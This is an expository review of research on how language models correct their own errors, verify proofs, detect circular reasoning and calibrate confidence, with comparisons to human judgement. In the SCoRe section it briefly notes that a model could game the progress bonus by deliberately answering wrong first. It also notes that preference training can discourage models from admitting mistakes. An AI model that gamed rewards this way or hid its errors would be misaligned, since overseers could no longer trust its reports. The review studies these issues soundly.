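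To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, the written-out working of a reasoning model. This cut the gap by 76%. The tests were mostly math, but more than 98% of the traces were on other subjects, so the model had learned a general habit of correcting mistakes rather than facts about the test problems.

Tsui also compared models' activations when an error was their own with their activations when it was the user's. Shifting the activations towards the "user" pattern made Llama and Qwen models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activations in that direction, so it must work mainly through another mechanism. Tsui suspects that the models learned to associate such words with rechecking during pretraining.

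The experiment shows that fine-tuning can remove most of the gap, but it does not show that fine-tuning created the gap. Pretraining text also contains few cases of authors correcting themselves, so a base model might have the same weakness. The test relies on the chat format, so it is hard to run on a base model.

### Reflection in base models

Other experiments have tested base models more directly. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took correct solutions to problems in math, code, logic and general knowledge, introduced errors and added "Wait,". They then checked whether the model still reached the right answer.

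Even a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on only 198 billion tokens corrected some errors. Accuracy rose as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computation used. Models also recovered from some errors without the added "Wait,", and did so more often with more pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the only source of the ability to correct errors.

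The researchers also tested the checkpoints on their own errors. One 32-billion-parameter checkpoint was asked which input would make a short program return a certain text, and it wrongly answered with that text. After "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and found the right input. The checkpoints corrected their own errors less often than planted ones, but the comparison is uneven because the test on their own errors kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

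The trends are more informative. Averaged over the six tasks, pretraining correlated at 0.72 with how often a model pointed out its own error, but only at 0.36 with how often it reached the right answer. Models seem to get better at recognizing their errors before they get better at fixing them. But every solution in this test was wrong too, so some of the increase could come from models learning that an admission of error often follows "Wait,".

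Without such a prompt, base models rarely stop to reconsider. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) found that a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters did so on about 0.6% of 500 math problems. When the base model was given the first part of a reasoning model's solution, ending just before the reasoning model had written "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases, while the reasoning model did so almost every time.

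This suggests a dormant ability, but the many-authors argument is a simpler explanation, since the reasoning model writes in a hesitant, conversational style where "wait" is likely. The model's internal states did differ before reflective and non-reflective continuations, and Zhu and colleagues used the difference to control how often models reconsidered. Increasing reflection raised accuracy by up to 12% on some tests. Suppressing it shortened answers by more than 32% with little loss of accuracy, so much of the reflection was probably unnecessary.

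### Where does "wait" come from?

When DeepSeek trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more common in its output. People described this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. If reinforcement learning creates this habit, "wait" should also appear in models that rarely used it before the training.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 such models, all trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Their accuracy on a standard set of 500 math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because the prompt format didn't suit the base model.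 Other phrases such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't replace "wait".

The exception was a model built on Qwen3-4B, which came to write "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Qwen3's pretraining gave extra weight to reasoning and synthetic data, so the base model may already have had a latent tendency to write the word, though its developers don't state whether those data included reasoning traces.

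In most other cases, the word came from training text. OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data. The training objective stayed the same, so the new text is a much more likely cause. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked it.

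Reinforcement learning then affects how often models write "Wait" in ways that depend on the method. OLMo-3's developers used a version that increased the word's frequency from about 5 to 13 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. A different version did not increase it in the same model. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write "Wait" often and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it stopped writing the word entirely.

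### The word and the ability

Counting how often a model writes "wait" is an unreliable way to measure self-checking, because a model can check its work without using the word or use it without finding anything. One model that learned from reasoning traces mostly wrote "but" and "perhaps" instead. Asking another model to judge whether a sentence contains a real revision can also be unreliable. One automated judge's labels showed revisions in OLMo-3's output becoming half as common during reinforcement learning, but experts who labelled the same sentences found that revisions became much more common.

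Kou and colleagues therefore tested whether the word signals an error. For each problem, they wrote the start of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic mistake. The model continued both, and they recorded whether it wrote a word of revision within two sentences. The results for "wait" in OLMo-3 were:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a mistake | 47.1% | 73.7% |
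| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well an alarm distinguishes two situations from how readily it goes off:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Before reinforcement learning, the two rates convert to −0.073 and −0.845, which gives a *d′* of 0.77. A higher *d′* means the alarm is more informative, and a lower *c* means it goes off more easily.

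Reinforcement learning made the model better at distinguishing mistakes from correct steps, and also made it write "wait" more often after either. If one step in ten contained a mistake, 21% of its "waits" would have followed a real mistake before this training and 24% afterwards. Most would still have been false alarms, so the word isn't proof that the model has found an error.

The test covers only planted arithmetic mistakes, but it measures false alarms, unlike the tests that add "Wait," to wrong solutions. It shows that reinforcement learning can improve error detection in a model that already detects some errors.

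### Putting mistakes into the pretraining text

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a version of the hidden-drafts argument by including in the training data the kind of mistakes writers usually delete. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated math problems in which each quantity depends on others. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depended on.

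Some models trained only on correct solutions. Others trained on solutions in which the researchers had inserted false starts, each followed by a marker for going back and then by the right step. At the highest setting, each step had a 50% chance of a false start. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% without false starts to 94% with them. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the models given false starts saw fewer problems, because their solutions were longer.

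Such training mostly didn't teach models to make mistakes. With a 20% chance of a false start in the training data, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The right step was still the most likely continuation at each point, so a model that tended to generate likely text usually produced it.

The experiment also shows that a model can have information about its mistakes without being able to repair them. Just after a model that had seen only correct solutions named a quantity it couldn't yet calculate, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state recognised the mistake about 60% of the time. The classifier was 99% accurate over all quantities, so the model's own mistakes were much harder to recognise than other wrong choices.

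When the researchers used a detector of this kind to trigger retries, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, so missed errors were part of the problem. But even with a perfect detector, the model could only retry at random, whereas a model whose pretraining data included corrections had learned how to make them.

Ye and colleagues then tried to teach correction after pretraining, by fine-tuning a small set of weights added to a model that had seen only correct solutions. This failed, even with as much training as in pretraining. Updating all of the model's weights worked, but required so much data that it amounted to continued pretraining.

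Tsui used the same light fine-tuning on Llama and greatly reduced its gap with only 5,306 examples. Llama probably responded better because its pretraining text already contained many corrections, for instance in forum threads, whereas the pretraining text of Ye and colleagues' models contained none. Light fine-tuning may bring out a skill learned in pretraining but struggle to create a new one.

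This is the best evidence that missing text can cause poor self-correction, because the researchers changed the text and kept the next-token objective. But the problems were artificial and had essentially one kind of mistake, and a real pretraining corpus already contains at least some corrections. The result may therefore overstate how much real models would gain from the same change.

### Rewarding the second attempt

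If a model already has some ability to correct errors, training can reward it for using that ability. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried supervised fine-tuning. They paired Gemini 1.5 Flash's wrong answers to math problems with right ones and trained the model to produce the right answer after the wrong one.

The model mainly learned to leave its answers unchanged. It became better at correcting the stored wrong answers but worse at correcting its own new ones, because training had changed the mistakes it made. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had a similar result. The model could get full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so the reward did little to encourage correction. Kou and colleagues' 17 models may also have become so much more accurate this way, without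 visibly revising their work.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing its first attempt, which makes repeating the first answer a poor strategy. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, a model that corrects a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. It gets 2 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The model could therefore get the highest reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened on math, where first attempts became more accurate.

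| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. SCoRe turned a loss of 11.2 points between attempts into a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The 1.2 points slightly understate how much better the model got at fixing mistakes, because after training it had fewer wrong answers to fix. But it still fixed only 14.5% of them, up from just under 10%.

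Repair improved more on code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another. The share of problems on which it fixed a wrong first attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. On math, leaving out the first of the method's two stages halved the gain between attempts.

### Teaching reasoning models to criticize

Reasoning models often reconsider their steps as they work, but this doesn't mean they can critique a finished solution. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. When prompted to critique their own solutions to competition problems, the smaller model never gave an informative critique and the larger one did so in 8.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by less than two points.

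The researchers suggest that the models had been trained only to answer questions directly. To provide the missing training, they had a stronger model solve problems, then critique its solutions after being told whether each answer was right. If an answer was wrong, the model used its critique to try again, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was right. They mixed these examples with ordinary solutions, for a total of 1,730 examples.

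After fine-tuning, the model critiques its solution and revises it until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit. The smaller model's average score on five tests rose from 51.1% to 61.9%. Fine-tuning on the same questions without critiques raised it only to 53.9%, and a second attempt without fine-tuning raised it to 53.7%. The critiques therefore improved the score beyond what more training or a second attempt did.

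The largest gain was on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where the score rose from 20.7% to 44.4% even though the critiques were about math. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores less than that may be failing to finish or to give its answer in the required form, and some of the gain could come from fixing such failures. The rise from 56.7% to 66.4% on one year's AIME, a math competition, is easier to interpret.

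Xu and colleagues got good results from supervised fine-tuning, while Kumar and colleagues did not. One important difference is that Kumar and colleagues used only a model's own attempts, while Xu and colleagues used critiques from a stronger model that had been told whether the answer was right.

### Checking a proof, and checking the checker

A proof can't be graded against an answer key, because its conclusion is usually known in advance. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find faults.

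They began by training the verifier. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier had to list each proof's faults and predict its grade, and its reward was higher the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' grade.

The verifier could still predict a low grade correctly while listing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to assess whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. Adding this assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself. The predicted grades remained just as accurate.

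Next, they trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. The proof's grade makes up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. With a well-justified assessment, the possible rewards include:

| Proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

When a model can't find a proof, admitting this is better than presenting a flawed one, and fixing the flaw before it finishes its answer is better still.

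The trained model became a useful judge of its own work. The proofs it graded highest out of 32 attempts were significantly better than average. On problems it failed to solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. With a great deal of computation, starting from 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, not the model's own verifier.

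In the last two rounds of training, the system also replaced the human graders. It checked each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier confirm any faults found, which is easier than finding them. If no check found a real fault, the system labelled the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if the verifier always missed a certain type of fault, proofs with that fault would have been labelled correct and used to train it.

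### Beyond checkable answers

There is reasonable evidence that the habit of self-correction transfers between subjects. Tsui's model learned it mostly from other subjects and used it on math, and Zhu and colleagues' method of increasing reflection worked on both math and science. However, all of these tests used questions with known right answers.

DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further because its training didn't require an answer key, but it still depended on experts who could agree about which proofs were valid. Developers could try the same method on legal arguments or policy advice, with experts in those fields listing faults instead of mathematicians. They would need graders who agree on what counts as a fault, and people tend to be lenient towards their own arguments. Where graders disagree, a verifier might learn their preferences rather than how to find errors.

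Preference training alone is unlikely to teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Raters see the finished answer, and if they prefer answers that show no hesitation, training on their choices can discourage the model from admitting and correcting a mistake. A developer could avoid this by rewarding accurate admissions of error separately from the quality of the answer, as DeepSeek did for proofs, but somebody still has to check whether each admission is accurate.

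## Can models recognise circular reasoning?

Language models are worse at noticing circular steps than false statements, at least in mathematics, where most of the testing has been done. Evidence is scarcer than for other kinds of self-critique, because most tests either count all flaws together or measure a different fault that is also called circular reasoning.

### A loop of support

Circularity is easiest to define by drawing an argument as a graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow from it to every statement it helps to support. Two wordings of the same claim count as one point. In a good argument, the arrows lead from accepted premises to the conclusion and never back. An argument is circular if following the arrows from a statement can lead back to it.

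Guo and colleagues reprint a short example by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. In outline, the proof runs:

1. The straight segment AC is the shortest path from A to C.
2. Going from A to B and then to C is another path, with length AB + BC.
3. B is not on the segment AC, because A, B and C form a triangle.
4. Therefore AB + BC > AC.

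All four statements are true, and the last follows from the others. But statement 1, which Gemini called a fundamental axiom, is a theorem in most formal versions of geometry, and its usual proof relies on statement 4. By statement 4, replacing two sides of a bent path with a straight segment makes the path shorter. Once this step is included, the argument is circular, because statement 1 depends on statement 4, which was itself derived from statement 1 and the others.

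Each line of the proof relies only on earlier ones, so the proof as written contains no loop. The loop appears when a reader asks what supports statement 1. A reader who instead accepts statement 1 as an axiom has a valid proof, though not a very informative one.

Euclid's proof of the triangle inequality isn't circular, because the facts about angles it uses don't depend on that inequality. Euclid extends AB beyond B to a point D, with BD equal to BC. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angles at C and D are equal. Angle ACD is larger than angle BCD, and so larger than the angle at D. In any triangle the longer side lies opposite the larger angle, so AD, which equals AB + BC, is longer than AC.

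### Why checking each step misses it

Gemini's proof would pass a check for false statements and invalid steps. Even "P, therefore P" is a valid inference, because its conclusion can't be false if its premise is true. But it gives anyone who doubts P no reason to believe it. To find the fault, a checker has to compare the unsupported premises with the conclusion and recognise the same claim in different words.

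A second example from Guo and colleagues is harder to spot. Gemini had to prove that a certain kind of sequence exists if and only if a number *d* is rational. In the first half, it assumed that the sequence exists and derived, among other things, that *d* is positive. In the second half, it had to prove that the sequence exists, and it used the fact that *d* is positive. Gemini had derived that fact from the existence of the sequence, so the second half assumed part of what it had to prove. A checker looking back would find that the fact was properly derived, but under an assumption that no longer applied. The circularity did little harm because the problem's conditions already make *d* positive.

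### Three faults with one name

Researchers use "circular reasoning" for at least three things:

| Fault | Pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Begging the question | A premise restates the conclusion | The conclusion has no independent support |
| Returning to an earlier step | A → C → A → B | The argument can still be valid, but part of it is wasted |
| Repetitive loop | A → C → A → C → … | The model may never reach a conclusion |

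*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), the main benchmark with a score for circularity, measures the second fault, a detour that returns to an earlier step. It classes this as a form of redundancy, because deleting the detour leaves a good solution. Magistral's proofs in the gap-filling test had the same fault when they returned to earlier steps.

In long reasoning, a model can repeat the same steps until it gives up or runs out of space. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in another attempt that Guo and colleagues reprint. It kept rechecking one argument by contradiction, wrote "I am stuck in this loop" and then gave the inequality it had been asked to prove as its final answer. A simple program can detect exact repetition by comparing text. Begging the question is much harder to detect automatically, because the premise and the conclusion may share hardly any words.

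### How often models write circular proofs

Guo and colleagues found that begging the question was uncommon in failed proofs, whatever the difficulty of the problem. Ten reasoning models attempted 200 problems from middle-school to undergraduate level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the types of error in the failed proofs.

Gemini's labels for the type of fault are less reliable than its overall grades. Experts checked its pass-or-fail verdicts on 240 proofs and mostly agreed with them, but the check didn't test whether Gemini had named the right type of fault. If models tend to overlook circularity, a model used as the judge will undercount it.

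Mahdavi and colleagues had former olympiad medallists and evaluators with doctoral training sort the faults in five models' olympiad solutions into six types. Invented facts were the most common type in four of the models. Begging the question was more common in geometry than in other subjects, perhaps because more geometry problems require a chain of logical statements instead of algebra.

In one of their examples, the model did correct work before taking a circular step. It was given a polynomial P in *x*, *y* and *z* that stays the same under three substitutions, and had to show that P depends only on *t* = *x*² + *y*² + *z*² − *xyz*. It correctly verified that *t* also stays the same under all three, then concluded that P must depend only on *t*. This was the claim it had to prove, so the evaluators labelled the solution as begging the question.

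They could also have called the last step invalid. Both *x*² and *x*⁴ stay the same when *x* changes sign, but *x*² is not a polynomial in *x*⁴. Because such labels overlap, two groups of evaluators could report quite different rates of circularity for the same proofs.

The fault predates reasoning models. Liu and others described it in 2023 in models' explanations of their own answers.

### Unsupported premises

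A premise that restates the conclusion is one kind of unsupported premise, and unsupported premises in general may be much more common. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight failed proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (June 2026) and found that every one contained at least one crucial claim without adequate justification. They confirmed no cases of invented citations, so checking the references would not have exposed the problem.

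Two of the proofs came close to circular reasoning. One asserted as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" that two probability measures were equivalent. This claim was false, and the problem had been designed to test it. The other proof assumed that no choice of certain test functions could cancel a particular term, when the problem was to determine whether some choice would work.

The audit covered one mid-range model and three questions, which the researchers chose because stronger models had already shown such faults on them. The result of eight out of eight is therefore not a general failure rate.

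Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector. Software searched each proof for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether the claim needed support. All five claims the second model flagged were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs had no such phrases around the faulty step. In one, Gemini applied a real theorem to a case that the theorem doesn't cover. The detector would also miss a circular premise stated without such phrases.

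### How well models detect circular steps

To build their benchmark, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct math solutions to contain particular faults. In 758 of the rewritten solutions, the reasoning returned to an earlier step. The researchers tested 25 models, some of them general chat or reasoning models and others process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution.

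The score combines performance on sound steps with performance on faulty ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything. On a solution with ten steps, three of them faulty, a model that approved every step would score about 41 if the two parts counted equally. Random guessing scores 50. The table gives some of the results:

| Grader | Circular steps | False statements | Contradictions between steps |
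|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.7 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 63.8 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| o1-mini | 63.7 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 62.8 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 70.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 71.6 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 50.3 | 49.4 | 44.5 |

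No model scored above 64 on circular steps. The four proprietary models averaged 62.0 on them and 72.4 on false statements, a gap of more than ten points. For people the gap was three points, although the human score for circular steps comes from one volunteer who marked 50 examples.

Models mainly failed by approving faulty steps. Across all types of fault, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judged 89.0% of sound steps correctly but only 49.8% of faulty ones.

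These models are now about two years old, and current ones probably do better. The benchmark also contains some errors. Volunteers checked a tenth of the rewritten solutions and accepted just over 92% of the changes as suitable examples of the intended fault. More importantly, a model could recognise every detour in this test and still accept a premise that restates the conclusion. Both tasks require comparing steps that may be far apart, so a low score on one is a reason to expect trouble with the other but does not establish it.

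### Lenient graders

*QEDBENCH* tests newer models on whole university-level proofs. Its 48 expert graders used a rubric that penalises circular reasoning, and seven models graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The experts failed about a third of all the proofs, so roughly one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was flawed.

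These rates cover every kind of flaw, including circular reasoning. In a graph theory problem, the models writing the proofs assumed a one-to-one correspondence that they had to verify. The experts criticised broken links between statements, whereas the model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Two of these graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

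More detailed instructions may not help much. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. An instruction to look for circularity might have just as little effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

The choice of grader can change a result considerably. Guo and colleagues had three models grade the same 200 proofs by an updated DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 37% of them, DeepSeek-R1 itself passed 56.5% and a model from ByteDance passed 65.5%. Early reasoning models judged solutions to olympiad problems even less reliably. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed five of them a correct solution beside one with an obvious fallacy, the best model picked the correct one 57% of the time.

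For a more controlled test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted faults that should lose a specific number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. By the study's main measures of agreement, the two experts agreed with each other better than any of 20 models agreed with the expert grades.

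The inserted faults included imprecise notation and lemmas applied without justification. The same method could produce proofs whose only fault is a premise that restates the conclusion, paired with versions in which that premise has independent support. These pairs would be a much better test of whether models recognise circularity than an overall grade.

### Does training step-level graders help?

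Training a model to grade steps seems to improve its detection of circularity only slightly. When Song and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B to act as a critic, it scored 54.9 on circular steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained step-level grader of the same family and size, scored 58.8. The trained grader had a larger advantage on false statements, 18 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the prompted model wrote a critique and the trained grader produced scores directly.

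Many step-level graders learn from labels that barely penalise circular steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes how Math-Shepherd's developers produced its labels. They cut off a solution after each step, had a model finish it several times, and scored the step by the share of attempts that reached the right answer. Returning to an earlier step hardly affects that share, since the model can carry on from there. A premise that assumes the right answer may even raise the share. Math-Shepherd scored 50.3 on circular steps, no better than guessing.

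A common test of these graders has the same weakness. Researchers generate eight solutions to a problem, have the grader choose one and check whether the chosen solution's final answer is right. Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well graders did on this test and how well they found faulty steps. Math-Shepherd was slightly better than a Qwen grader at choosing solutions but far worse at finding faulty steps. A developer who relied on this test would have little reason to improve a grader's ability to detect circular reasoning.

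Skywork-PRM-7B came within a point of the best model on circular steps in math, so a small trained grader can do relatively well. But its score fell to 53.6 in biology and 51.1 in chemistry. ReasonEval-7B, another trained grader, did better outside math, scoring 50.1 in math, 62.9 in biology and 60.1 in chemistry. Neither grader seems to have learned to detect circular steps in general.

Pisano and Navigli produced more precise labels from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a required order. Planning software can find the best solution and compare any other move with it. The best move gets a reward of 1, a move that forces the plan to return to an earlier state gets 0.5, and an impossible move gets 0. Adding about a million of these labelled moves to existing training data improved graders on mathematical and other reasoning.

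These labels directly penalise returning to an earlier step. They can't teach a model to recognise begging the question, because a planning puzzle has no premises that could restate its goal. To learn this, a grader needs examples of arguments that experts have marked as circular, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from experts' grades of proofs.

### Where the weakness might come from

None of these studies compares base models with their post-trained versions on circular arguments, so the evidence about origin is indirect.

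Some circular proofs plausibly come from pretraining. "A straight line is the shortest path" is a familiar explanation of the triangle inequality, and Gemini may have reproduced it. Models also get little practice at noticing circularity during pretraining, unless someone in the text objects to it. A request to prove something also states the conclusion before the model starts reasoning. This could make the model more likely to produce premises that resemble the conclusion, just as GPT-4's wrong price for the pen influenced the explanation that followed.

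Rewards for correct final answers don't correct circular reasoning, because a circular solution earns full reward if its answer is right. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that such rewards explain why reasoning models invent facts, and the same argument would apply to circular reasoning. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

Some later training seems to help. In Song and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 5.7 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on circular steps and 5.6 points higher on contradictions between steps. These were its largest gains, and detecting either fault requires comparing one step with another. This is only one pair of models, and Google may have changed more than the reasoning training.

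On this evidence, it seems more likely that neither training stage rewards this skill much than that one of them introduced a defect. Researchers could test this by showing saved checkpoints of an open model pairs of arguments that differ in one premise, which restates the conclusion in the first argument and supports it independently in the second. They could then measure how much more probability each checkpoint gives to the word "circular" for the first argument. A base model can do this without following instructions if the prompt includes a few worked examples.

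### Formal proofs and ordinary arguments

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major open problems, many of them with versions checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Circular derivations can't pass this check, because Lean accepts a theorem only if its proof rests on axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Proofs by induction may refer to the theorem itself, but only for smaller cases, so the chain of references ends.

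Anyone formalising Gemini's triangle proof in Lean would first have to prove that a straight segment is the shortest path. Lean would reject that proof if it used the triangle inequality, which would not yet have been proved. The writer could instead declare the shortest-path claim an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so a reader would see the assumption. A model using Lean can therefore produce a non-circular proof even if it is poor at recognising circular arguments.

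Lean offers no such protection against circular reasoning in ordinary language. A legal brief or a policy memo has no agreed list of axioms, and whether two sentences make the same claim is often a matter of judgement. Suppose somebody argues that a tax is unjust because it takes money that people are entitled to keep. This is circular if "entitled to keep" just means that taking the money would be unjust, but not if it rests on a separate theory of property. Anyone translating the argument into Lean would first have to decide which meaning was intended, which would settle whether the argument is circular.

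## How do people perform on the same tasks?

People have similar weaknesses. They overestimate what they know, change their answers when asked again, and accept arguments of their own that they would reject from someone else. When researchers ask people and models how sure they are of their answers to the same questions, neither group's confidence is consistently more accurate. Few studies directly compare people and models on consistency or self-critique, so much of the evidence comes from human experiments that only resemble the tests of models.

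### Overconfidence in people

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed research on people's confidence and found that they were overconfident in most tasks. In some experiments, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained an unknown number. The number should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time.

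People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In 16 experiments or parts of experiments with two-option questions, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.91, so people adjusted for difficulty, but not enough.

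A little knowledge can improve calibration considerably. One group of volunteers studied ten handwriting samples labelled as European or American, then identified 71% of new samples correctly and was much better calibrated than a group whose samples had no labels. Expertise did not improve calibration further. Psychology students answered 76% of questions correctly in both psychology and general knowledge, and their calibration was the same in both.

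Weather forecasters were a striking exception to the general overconfidence. They had given probabilities every day for years, though Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether this practice explained their success. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and all three groups get regular feedback. Damani and colleagues gave their model similar feedback by rewarding accurate confidence.

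*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found a hard–easy effect in 11 post-trained models. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test and underconfident on science trivia.

To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had reached. The models also estimated the probability that their prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers could check these estimates against official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%.

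The effect was much weaker in the five models that developers market as reasoning models. Their predictions were about as good as those of the six chat models, but their expected calibration error averaged 0.04, compared with 0.15. A human-like pattern of overconfidence is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. The comparison can't show that reasoning training caused the difference, because the models also differed in other ways.

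### The same questions for people and chatbots

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks. The participants predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified quick sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. They gave their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score.

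The researchers compared each chatbot's average error in estimating its own score with people's. The chatbots did better in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in seven. The researchers also compared how well confidence in single answers separated right answers from wrong ones. Here the chatbots did better in ten of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in four. Both groups were often poor at this. On general trivia, people's confidence was no better than guessing at identifying their right answers.

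Errors in estimated scores can make individuals look worse calibrated than they are, because those errors partly reflect luck. On average, people in the football study got 60.6% of their predictions right and estimated 58.7%, but the typical individual's estimate was off by 15.7 percentage points. Much of that error was luck. Someone who knew they had a 61% chance of being right about each of 15 games would still be off by about ten points on average. ChatGPT's average error was 9.4 points, roughly what luck alone would produce.

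In the last three studies, participants estimated their scores after a short practice round and again after the main questions. Nobody saw their main-round results before the second estimate. The studies therefore tested whether doing a task improves people's estimates, and they can't show whether people or models learn from seeing their results. The table gives the average error, in number of questions, before and after the main round:

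| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 2.95 → 2.36 | 1.47 → 3.67 | 9.10 → 13.47 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 22 general trivia questions | 3.51 → 3.72 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 2.15 → 1.44 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
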